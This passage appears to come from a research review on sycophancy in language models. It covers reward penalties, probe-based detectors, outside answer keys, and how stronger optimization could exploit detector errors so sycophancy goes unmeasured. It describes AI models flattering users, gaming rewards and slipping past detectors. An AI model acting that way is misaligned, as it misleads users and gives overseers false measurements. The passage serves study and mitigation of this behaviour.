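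When every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one by one point, the required penalty λ is 1 at any β. In other cases it depends on the pressure. In the earlier example, 1% of agreeing answers score 3, the rest score 0, and corrections score 1. The required penalty there is 0 at β = 2 and 0.85 at β = 4, so a developer who set it under light pressure would leave it out.

Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all false-belief prompts. It keeps the average rate of agreement at the base policy's level, though the rate can still rise on some prompts and fall on others. Neither version reduces sycophancy already present before optimization, and they did not test either one in training.

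Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations, to tell sycophantic answers from others, and subtracted its score from the reward. They weighted the score so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward among answers to the same prompt.

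The experiment used feedback on 300 poems, with the user saying they really liked the poem, really disliked it, or nothing at all. GPT-4 judged how much the stated opinion changed the feedback's tone. Under the original reward, best-of-n sampling made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely as n rose to 32, whereas sycophancy fell under the corrected reward.

Papadatos and Freedman's result shows that the penalty can work under light optimization pressure, since choosing the best of 32 answers applies only about 2.5 nats. They did not use reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that probes can be brittle. Their method also needs the reward model's internal activations, which many developers of leading models don't share.

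Stronger optimization could also exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues point out that agreement is often implicit or conveyed by selective framing, so any practical detector will make mistakes. Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief 10% of the time, agreement scores one point higher than correction, and the detector misses 5% of agreeing answers. Even if the penalty eliminates every agreeing answer the detector catches, the policy agrees 23% of the time at β = 4 and 69% at β = 6. The detector would miss nearly all of those answers, so a developer who also used it to measure sycophancy would find almost none.

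The correction also requires knowing which prompts contain a false belief, and evaluators who share the user's mistake can't identify those prompts. A penalty on agreement applied to every prompt would push the policy to contradict users who are right.

### Information from outside the evaluators

For some tasks, a program can check the answer without relying on anyone's opinion. Shapira and colleagues note that if such a check favours wrong answers, the fault lies in its specification. Designers can then correct it. But a check helps only with the errors it covers, as the two-test programming reward of Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed.

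An answer key can be useful even when it covers few prompts. Suppose evaluators make 400 comparisons on prompts that contain a known false belief, each time choosing between an answer that agrees with the belief and one that corrects it. A developer could then estimate the evaluators' tilt with a standard error of about 0.1, which is small enough to detect a 60% preference for agreement (a tilt of 0.4).

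It is less clear whether corrections on checkable questions carry over to other questions. Papadatos and Freedman describe earlier work that fine-tuned models on survey questions with correct answers that ignored the user's opinion. Sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on such questions but did not fall on questions about politics or philosophy. Their own probe recognized sycophancy in a set of political questions outside its training data, which suggests that detecting sycophancy may generalize better than training it away.

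Different raters can also provide outside information, though they would help more with a shared mistake than with a dislike of rude corrections. Developers who choose raters for their knowledge of the subject must also decide who is knowledgeable.

Shapira and colleagues also think their analysis supports feedback based on written rules or on other models. The 2026 experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues and by Wang are reasons for caution, because their judge models made policies slightly more sycophantic or came to accept mostly wrong solutions. A judge model is a better source of outside information if it can consult the right answer.

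Many questions have no agreed answer, such as whether a poem is good or whether a user was right to cut off a friend. The poem experiment suggests a partial test for these questions, removing the user's opinion from the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. This requires no answer key or expert, but it reveals only errors that depend on what the user has said. If the evaluators themselves hold a false belief, they may reward answers that repeat it even when the user never mentions it, and the test would miss that error.
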